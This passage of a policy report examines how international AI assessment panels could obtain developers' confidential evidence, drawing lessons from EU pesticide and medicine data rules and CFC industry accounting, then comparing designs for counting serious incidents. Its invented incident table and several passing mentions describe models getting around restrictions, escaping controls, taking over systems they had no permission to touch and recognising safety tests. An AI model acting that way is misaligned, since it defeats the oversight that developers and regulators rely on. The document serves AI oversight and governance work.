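The notification rule largely removes the ambiguity that Dye described, because EFSA learns of a study before anyone knows its result. Axel Mie and Christina Rudén documented the problem in 2023, when they examined 35 studies that companies had given to the EPA on how pesticides affect the developing brain and found that the companies had not given 9 of them to EU authorities. The rule does not cover studies done before 2021 or those a company runs for its own information.

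### Clinical reports under Policy 0070

A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU usually needs a favourable opinion from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), so the agency was already receiving full clinical reports when it adopted Policy 0070 in 2014. Under that policy, EMA also publishes the reports after a decision on the medicine. The company hides information that could identify patients and proposes which commercial details to remove, and EMA accepts or rejects each commercial redaction. Anyone can register to read the reports on screen, and people who identify themselves can download them for non-commercial research.

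In the first year, to October 2017, EMA published reports on 50 medicines, totalling about 1.3 million pages. It accepted only 24% of the commercial redactions that companies proposed, and about one page in 10,000 contained one. A total of 3,641 users downloaded documents for research more than 80,000 times. These researchers only had to fill in a form, whereas Cochrane's reviewers had spent years arguing for access to the reports on oseltamivir.

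The 24% suggests that the result depends heavily on who decides. It does not show that the rest were dishonest, since companies may ask for more redactions than they expect to get. Anthropic, by contrast, has the final say over redactions in its own risk reports.

EMA has been slow to publish. It aimed to do so within 60 days of a decision but often took more than a year. It suspended most of the work in December 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. Apart from an exception for COVID-19 products, it resumed only in September 2023, starting with medicines that contained new active substances. EMA could stop for nearly five years because it was following its own policy, whereas EFSA could not have suspended the pesticide regulation, which is law.

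During the suspension, researchers could still request individual reports. In January 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected appeals by two companies that wanted EMA to keep reports secret. The court found no general presumption that such reports are confidential, so a company has to explain how releasing a specific passage would harm it.

### How an accountant combined producers' figures

In the 1970s scientists began to suspect that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were destroying the ozone layer. To estimate the damage, they needed to know how much gas the world was releasing. Each producer knew its own output but did not want competitors to see it.

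The producers solved this by sending their figures to an accountant. Their trade association organised the collection, which the industry's research programme, the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS), later took over. AFEAS's *Production, sales and atmospheric release of fluorocarbons through 1995* describes the purpose as giving scientists data on releases. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) shows the method:

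1. Each producer sent a questionnaire directly to the accounting firm Alexander Grant, with its production, sales and an estimate of its likely error.
2. The firm added up the figures.
3. The association published the totals for each year since 1931, with sales divided by use and by hemisphere. It named the 20 producers but gave no figures for any of them.

The chemical company Du Pont then converted the totals into releases by estimating how long the gas stays in each kind of product. It assumed, for example, that a spray can releases its gas about six months after production, and that rigid foam loses 10% during manufacture and 4.5% a year for the next 20 years. Scientists could compare the results with atmospheric measurements, and for many years the two matched well.

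The accounting firm, Alexander Grant, kept the figures confidential but stated that it had not tried to verify the questionnaires independently. The producers had classed 72 million pounds of American CFC-12 sales in 1976 as long-lasting sealed refrigeration, but an outside study by the Rand Corporation estimated that household refrigerators and freezers, the only products that lasted that long, took just 6 million. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *World Production and Release of Chlorofluorocarbons 11 and 12 Through 1981* (1982) calls this a "serious discrepancy" and reclassifies nearly all the refrigeration gas as leaking within about four years instead of twelve.

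Producers that did not take part caused larger errors. The Soviet Union had published no figures since 1975, so the association had to guess. It first assumed that production grew 3% a year, then switched to 18%, the rate before 1975. The switch raised its estimate of 1981 CFC-12 production in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe from about 94 million pounds to 214 million. The difference equals 12% of estimated world production, while the reporting companies put their own combined error at about 1%.

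The AFEAS survey's coverage later fell sharply as production moved to developing countries. By 2002 it covered only 30 to 35% of the world's CFC production, according to the *Task Force on Emissions Discrepancies Report* (2006) by TEAP, the technical panel that advises governments on the ozone treaty. Some producers in China, India and South Korea were outside the survey. TEAP also complained that the companies had never fully explained how they assigned sales to different uses, and that reporting by hemisphere hid where the gas went.

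By then the Montreal Protocol of 1987 legally required governments to report production. Their figures covered many more producers but did not show how people used the gas, so TEAP needed both sources. The legal requirement did not ensure that reports were accurate. Atmospheric measurements showed that CFC-11 emissions were rising again after 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. The UN's Ozone Secretariat reports that a large part of the increase came from eastern China and that TEAP could not explain the increase by reported production. Emissions fell after scientists made the discrepancy public.

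### Which of these conditions AI lacks

Regulators' strongest means of getting company data was the power to withhold approval, which is mostly missing for AI. No frontier model needs a safety approval before launch in the United States or the EU. The European Commission can usually intervene only after launch, and China's pre-launch assessments mainly concern unlawful content. The international AI panels have even less leverage, since a developer loses nothing if the Safety Report leaves out its model. JMPR gets confidential data as an advisory panel rather than a regulator, but only because governments attach something valuable to its advice.

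AI developers have some legal duties to report, but they report to officials and not to international panels. None of the AI laws in the EU, California and New York requires developers to announce tests in advance, whereas the EU requires companies to announce pesticide studies before they start. Such a rule would be harder to apply to AI, because developers run thousands of informal tests while building a model, but it could cover the dangerous-capability tests that they use to justify a release.

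**Standard protocols** are further away for AI. International guidelines for animal cancer studies set the length of a study and require at least 50 animals of each sex in every dose group. Under the rules of Good Laboratory Practice, laboratories must keep their raw data and accept inspections. American regulators introduced these rules after discovering in the 1970s that a large testing company, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, had falsified results. The protocols did not prevent the dispute over glyphosate, but experts could use them to compare studies.

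AI developers have no agreed design for most tests of dangerous abilities. The STREAM standard covers how to report a test, not how to run it. A standard protocol would also go out of date as models reach near-maximum scores on the tests. Models can also recognise a safety test, unlike the rats used in pesticide studies. Pesticide reviews can be slow because the molecule stays the same for decades. JMPR took almost two years from its call for data to its published report, which would be far too slow for frontier models.

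**A neutral intermediary** is the easiest of the four to create because it needs no new law, and some proposals for AI panels borrow the idea. An accountant could add up developers' incident counts or their spending on safety tests. The companies would first have to agree on definitions, because one developer may count as an incident what another ignores, whereas a ton of CFC-11 is the same at every factory. Totals also conceal individual figures less well when few companies report. If only two developers reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's exactly, which no company could do with 20 producers. As with CFCs, a scheme that covered only American companies would miss much of the world's production.

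The ozone scientists could also check company data without negotiating for access. CFCs mix through the atmosphere, so a laboratory on a remote island could measure the output of a factory that reported nothing. If a company keeps an AI model internal, outsiders may have nothing to measure.

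## Proposals to give international AI panels access to developers' evidence

When a developer uses a model only internally, an international panel can learn what happened only from the developer or from someone the developer has given access. Several groups have proposed ways to give panels this evidence, the earliest before the Safety Report existed. They mostly agree that assessors need company data, but few explain how a panel would get it.

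### How the proposals deal with company data

In October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit, seven people proposed an international panel on AI safety inspired by the IPCC. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the developer Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) calls for the panel to validate the evidence on what AI can do and how fast it is improving. The panel would have no regulatory powers, and it would protect intellectual property so that "all major actors feel comfortable sharing information at a high level of detail".

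The proposal's published summary does not specify who would read the companies' information, what the panel could publish or what would happen if a company refused. A panel usually needs the underlying records to validate a test result, so the plan depended on companies, like those that two of its authors ran, sharing them voluntarily. The two authors' support suggests that some developers accepted early on that a panel should see more than the public does.

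*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), written after a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the University of Oxford, pointed out that the British-led report had no way to use proprietary data. The paper called for a channel for company data. It also recommended two assessments, a broad one by the UN and a faster, more technical one on advanced AI. Two such reports now exist, but governments have not set up the data channel.

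One proposed channel for developers' evidence would consist of *trusted intermediaries*, organisations that collect companies' test results, deployment statistics and observed impacts, then filter, combine and anonymise them for publication. Government AI safety institutes could do this work, and reporting duties or legal protection could encourage companies to supply accurate data. Pouget and colleagues left the details to others. They also doubted that the International Science Council, one possible host for the technical report, would have a strong position in dealing with companies, because its ties to governments are weaker than those of the other possible hosts.

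The UN panel's request is more modest. In July 2026 its members called platforms for "structured dialogue" between developers, governments and scientists "critical", and described the existing summits and forums as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". The United Nations report suggests a permanent UN platform as one promising option. The panel's list of next steps includes thematic briefs and consultations but no request for company records. Dialogue could help the panel work out which questions to ask and avoid misreading results. But each developer would still choose what to reveal, and the same report criticises how safety assurance depends on developers' goodwill.

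The most detailed rules for access come from work on *independent verification organisations*, licensed bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the verifier write down its questions, methods and data needs before testing begins. An oversight body would decide whether the requests were proportionate. A company that objected would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. If the verifier still lacked the data, it could publish a finding of "insufficient evidence", so a company would gain less by withholding data.

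Kalkar and colleagues propose giving different readers different versions of the results. The company and the oversight body would get the full report, policymakers and standards bodies would get anonymous findings combined from many evaluations, and the public would get a statement of what the verifier examined, what it concluded and what limits apply. They do not name an international panel among the recipients, but the combined findings would suit one well. A panel may have to wait for these findings, because the law California passed in September 2026 lets verifiers apply for official status but does not oblige developers to use them, and compulsory audits in Illinois do not start until 2028.

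Governments are also discussing a new body, an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. The November open letter to EU leaders endorsed it, according to Uuk. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants the board set up very quickly. Bello (2026) argues in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* that Canada and the EU should jointly demand visibility into unreleased models. If the countries that host the developers agreed, a treaty could give such a board powers that neither assessment has.

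### The EU's scientific panel

The EU already has a panel of scientists that can set a legal demand for documents in motion. The AI Act created it to advise the AI Office, and the European Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026. They may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel can obtain a company's documents:

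1. The Commission appoints one member as rapporteur for a particular task, usually with two others as contributors.
2. At least a third of the members, or 20 of the 60, authorise the rapporteur to ask for documents.
3. The rapporteur explains why the task is impossible without them and why a smaller request would not do.
4. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, the Commission can send the company a formal request.
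5. The rapporteur and contributors read the documents through a secure system for a limited time. The AI Office can refuse them access if it foresees a risk to confidentiality.

The panel can also send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's systemic-risk category. An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel, which is 31 of its 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to act on the alert or close it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the company to take measures. The Commission can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation, which is the main legal way for them to get access to a model itself.

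Panel members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but to obtain documents they need the Commission to appoint a rapporteur and its AI Office to approve the request. This dependence also weakens alerts, because members need grounds for suspicion before they can raise one about an unreleased model, and the company may hold the only evidence.

The panel has influenced at least one round of questions to developers. After a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents, as the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports. The AI Office used its own powers to make these requests, so they did not test the five steps above. The Commission's November account mentions no qualified alert and no document request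 by a rapporteur. There may have been some, since the rules do not expressly require the Commission to publish either.

Even this informal route let the scientists put questions to developers that the law obliges them to answer, which neither international assessment can do. But the answers go to a regulator, and the scientists who helped write the questions may not publish confidential information from them. Yoshua Bengio is a member of the EU panel, leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. If he read a developer's file as an EU rapporteur, he could not use it in the Safety Report or the UN panel's report.

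### Four designs for counting incidents

Suppose an international panel wants to know how many serious incidents occurred in developers' internal deployment last year. It counts an incident as serious if a model got around a restriction and exposed, damaged or took control of something it had no permission to touch. The table gives invented figures for four developers.

| Developer | Serious incidents that occurred | In the developer's logs | Classed as serious by the developer |
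|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 12 |

The developers' monitoring missed 20 of the 40 incidents. Staff classed 8 of the 20 logged incidents as minor, although those 8 meet the panel's definition. The panel does not know any of this when it starts.

#### Panel members read the files

The panel agrees confidentiality terms with each participating developer and appoints a few members to read the logs on a secure system. Developer D refuses to take part. At the other three, the readers apply the panel's definition and find 9, 5 and 4 incidents. The panel reports at least 18 serious incidents at three of the four developers.

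This design brings the panel closest to the original evidence and lets it correct the developers' classifications, since A, B and C had classed only 10 of the 18 as serious. The public can check the panel's definition and method but not the logs.

The amount of reading is a serious obstacle. Anthropic's widened search for incidents covered about 481 million transcripts, far more than any group of scientists could read. But scientists could read a random sample of the cases that a developer had classed as minor, provided they drew the sample themselves. If the developer had misclassified 5% of those cases, a sample of 60 would contain at least one misclassified case about 95% of the time, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%.

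A developer could undermine the readers' review by leaving out a set of logs. Anthropic accidentally left out a set in its own first search, so the readers should ask for an inventory of every system that keeps logs and interview the staff who run those systems. A developer could also refuse, as D did.

#### Companies answer standard questions

The panel publishes a questionnaire, and each developer answers in public, as companies already do under the OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process. If four developers report 6, 3, 1 and 2 incidents, the panel reports a total of 12.

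Everyone sees the same answers and knows who gave them. Readers can compare them with the previous year's answers, other companies' answers and any evidence that later emerges in court. But the figures reflect each developer's judgement of which incidents are serious. Developer C reports half as many incidents as Developer D, although C's logs contain twice as many that meet the panel's definition as D's do.

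Developers can answer a questionnaire truthfully but reveal little, by giving vague answers or defining terms narrowly. A panel could make this harder by asking for the number of incidents at several levels of severity, with a short description of a typical case at each level. The descriptions would show readers what each developer counted at each level. The panel could also ask how many logs each developer had searched, which would help readers judge whether a low count reflects few incidents or a limited search.

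#### An intermediary publishes totals

In this design, each developer sends its figures to an organisation they all trust, which publishes only the total. The accountants who combined CFC producers' figures worked this way, and the trusted intermediaries that Pouget and colleagues proposed could do the same.

If the intermediary only adds up what it receives, the total is again 12. If it also has the right to inspect the logs and applies one definition to them all, the total is 20. That is more than the 18 the panel's own readers found, because D may be more willing to take part if nobody will learn its individual figure.

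Developers could add up their incident counts without showing them to anyone. With four developers, A picks a large secret number, say 5,000, adds its 6 incidents and passes 5,006 to B. B adds 3 and passes on 5,009, C makes it 5,010 and D makes it 5,012. D returns this to A, which subtracts 5,000 and announces 12. No developer has seen another's figure, although two could work out the figure of the one between them by comparing the totals they sent and received. Stronger cryptographic versions of this method protect against that. None of these methods lets anyone check whether the figures are true, whereas an intermediary with access to the developers' logs could.

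Readers can check the definition of an incident, the number of participants and whether the intermediary audited anything, but not whether the incidents were spread evenly or came mostly from one company. That matters a great deal to a government deciding whom to regulate. The intermediary should also pool the number of hours AI agents worked, because 20 incidents in ten million hours would be less alarming than 20 in ten thousand.

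A company could defeat the scheme by sending a low figure to an intermediary that has no inspection rights. It could also bargain for a narrow definition when the scheme is set up, and threaten to leave if refused.

#### National institutes test and pass on findings

A government institute examines the developers it has access to and sends the panel the findings that its agreements and national law allow it to share. Suppose one institute inspects developers A and B and counts 14 incidents, while another government oversees C and D and doesn't share its findings. The panel would then report 14 incidents at A and B, without the findings on C and D.

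The institute has to inspect company records to produce this figure, because testing a model does not reveal past incidents. Institutes have so far been better known for testing models, although the EU's AI Office has used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to ask experts about embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. An office with legal powers and evaluators on site would be well placed to both test models and inspect records.

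The panel sees the institute's finding and perhaps its working papers. Readers can check whatever the institute publishes about its methods, and a second institute with access to the same developer could repeat the count.

A developer can defeat this design by granting access to its models but not its logs, or by signing an agreement that bars the institute from sharing results abroad. Governments can also defeat it, perhaps to protect a successful national company or to keep quiet about a weakness that their intelligence agencies find useful.

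#### How the results compare

| Design | Published count | What the panel sees | What readers can check | How a company could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members read files | 18, at three developers | The logs | The definition and method | Refuse, or leave out some logs |
| Standard questions | 12 | Written answers | Every answer, by company | Answer vaguely or define incidents narrowly |
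| Intermediary that only adds | 12 | A total | The definition and number of participants | Send a low figure |
| Intermediary that inspects logs | 20 | A total and a description of the audit | The definition, participants and audit method | Hide logs, or leave the scheme |
| National institutes | 14, at two developers | The institutes' findings | The institutes' published methods | Withhold logs or permission to share |

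The same incidents produce four different counts. A panel that switched from a questionnaire to an intermediary that carries out inspections would report a 67% rise in incidents, from 12 to 20, in a year when the actual number had not changed. It should therefore publish the definition it used and the number of developers covered next to every count.

All of the designs miss the 20 incidents that were never logged. Staging incidents to test how many each developer detects could provide an estimate of the total. In the example, the four developers would detect 75%, 50%, 50% and 20% of staged incidents, and dividing each developer's logged count by its detection rate gives a total of 40. An inspecting intermediary could do this calculation without revealing D's 20% rate.

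A panel could combine these designs. Public answers would show what each company had reported, and an audited total would show how far those answers fell short as a group. In the example, the gap between 12 and 20 would show that developers were undercounting, but not which ones. Panel members could reserve confidential reading for the few cases where the details matter most.

### Leaks and rival states

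Developers have good reason to worry about letting an international panel read their files. A description of how a model escaped its controls could help an attacker, and a foreign intelligence service might find it easier to approach a scientist on the panel than to break into a company. The EU's rules limit this risk by restricting access to three people. A panel can limit it further by requesting only the evidence it needs. It does not need a model's weights or training recipe to count incidents, and it can usually wait to read about a weakness until the developer has fixed it.

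Panel members face weaker penalties for leaks than most people who handle company secrets. The EU can dismiss an expert who leaks secrets. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers that mishandle secrets to lose their licence and face legal consequences. UN experts on mission have legal immunity for what they do in that role, so a company harmed by a leak might have to persuade the Secretary-General to waive that immunity before taking legal action. A panel that wanted access to sensitive files would probably have to offer companies an agreed way to obtain redress.

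Membership is a harder problem for the UN, whose panel has two members from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. An American developer might refuse to show its security failures to a group with Chinese and Russian members, and a Chinese developer might object to the American members. The European Commission's list of members for the EU's panel also includes two Americans and one Chinese national, but at least four-fifths of the panel must come from the EU and its close partners, and the Commission can consider security when it chooses who works on a task.

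The UN panel could also select a few readers for each file, but the choice would be political. If American files went only to members from friendly countries, other governments would have less reason to believe the result. Nationality is also a crude guide to loyalty, since many AI researchers work outside their home countries. Having an intermediary give the panel only totals would largely avoid this problem, because every member would see the same figures without seeing the files.

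### Conclusions that others cannot check

If only three of a panel's 60 members can read a confidential file, the other 57 have to decide whether to endorse a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. This happens to some extent in every large assessment, because nobody reads all the sources, but a member who doubts a claim about a published paper can read the paper. When the file is confidential, the other members can't check it, so a mistake by the three readers could end up unnoticed in a report that carries the whole panel's authority.

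Two pairs of members could read the same file separately and write down their conclusions before comparing them. If they disagreed, the rest of the panel would know that the evidence was open to interpretation. Adding a second pair would double the number of readers and somewhat increase the risk of a leak, so it is worth doing only for important findings.

If a panel relies on secret files, readers outside it are worse off because they cannot see the evidence. The panel would be asking them to trust it, much as developers do now, although the Safety Report's rules call for an open process. Detailed public summaries of the files would help, as similar summaries helped IARC with the glyphosate studies.

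A panel could also state each important conclusion twice, once from public evidence alone and once with the confidential evidence added. For example, it might write that public reports describe 12 serious incidents, 10 of them at three developers, and that members who read those three developers' logs counted 18 there. Readers could then see how much of each conclusion they had to take on trust. Over several years, comparing the two versions would show whether withheld evidence usually makes AI look more dangerous or less, which outsiders can now judge only from a handful of cases.

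If a panel cannot publish even that much, it would do better to leave the confidential evidence out of its conclusions and use it to decide what to investigate next. It could report that the evidence is insufficient and name the records that would settle the question.

### Dependence on whoever grants access

An international panel would be tempted, as METR was, to avoid disputes with companies that could end its access. The temptation could be stronger for a panel, because losing access to one large developer would leave an obvious gap in the next year's report.

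If every developer signed the same multi-year agreement, none could demand special treatment after an unfavourable finding. The panel could also announce in advance that it would name any company that withdrew. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitrator to settle disputes over access, but companies could ignore its decisions unless a law or contract made them binding.

A panel that gets access through a regulator has to please the regulator rather than the developers. The EU's AI Office, for example, might hesitate to approve a request that could expose its own slow enforcement. The Office must report the requests it receives and its decisions on them to a board of member states. If it also published a yearly count of approvals and refusals, outsiders could see whether it rejected most requests.

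The most basic objection is that a panel without legal powers will get evidence mainly from companies that have little to hide. The EU, by contrast, can compel answers, and its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that access to models would also become mandatory "where necessary" from August 2026, according to Agence Europe. But *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers still dispute how far the AI Act applies to incidents during testing.

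An international body is unlikely to gain the power to compel developers worldwide to share evidence for now. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) describes a September statement at the UN in which 20 countries called for stronger oversight. At the time, the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI. The UN panel could not overcome that opposition on its own, since even a new General Assembly resolution would not bind a company.

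Governments that want better assessments can give developers a reason to cooperate. Companies send data to an international pesticide panel because its advice affects whether farmers can export treated crops. A government could similarly refuse to buy AI services from a developer that had not answered an international panel's questions. Smaller countries would have more influence if several adopted the same rule.

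The questionnaire needs the least preparation. The UN panel plans structured consultations and has offered to take on new tasks from governments, so governments could ask it to put the incident question to every frontier developer before its 2027 report. Some companies would answer badly or not at all, but the panel could publish which companies answered, which refused and which do not count incidents.
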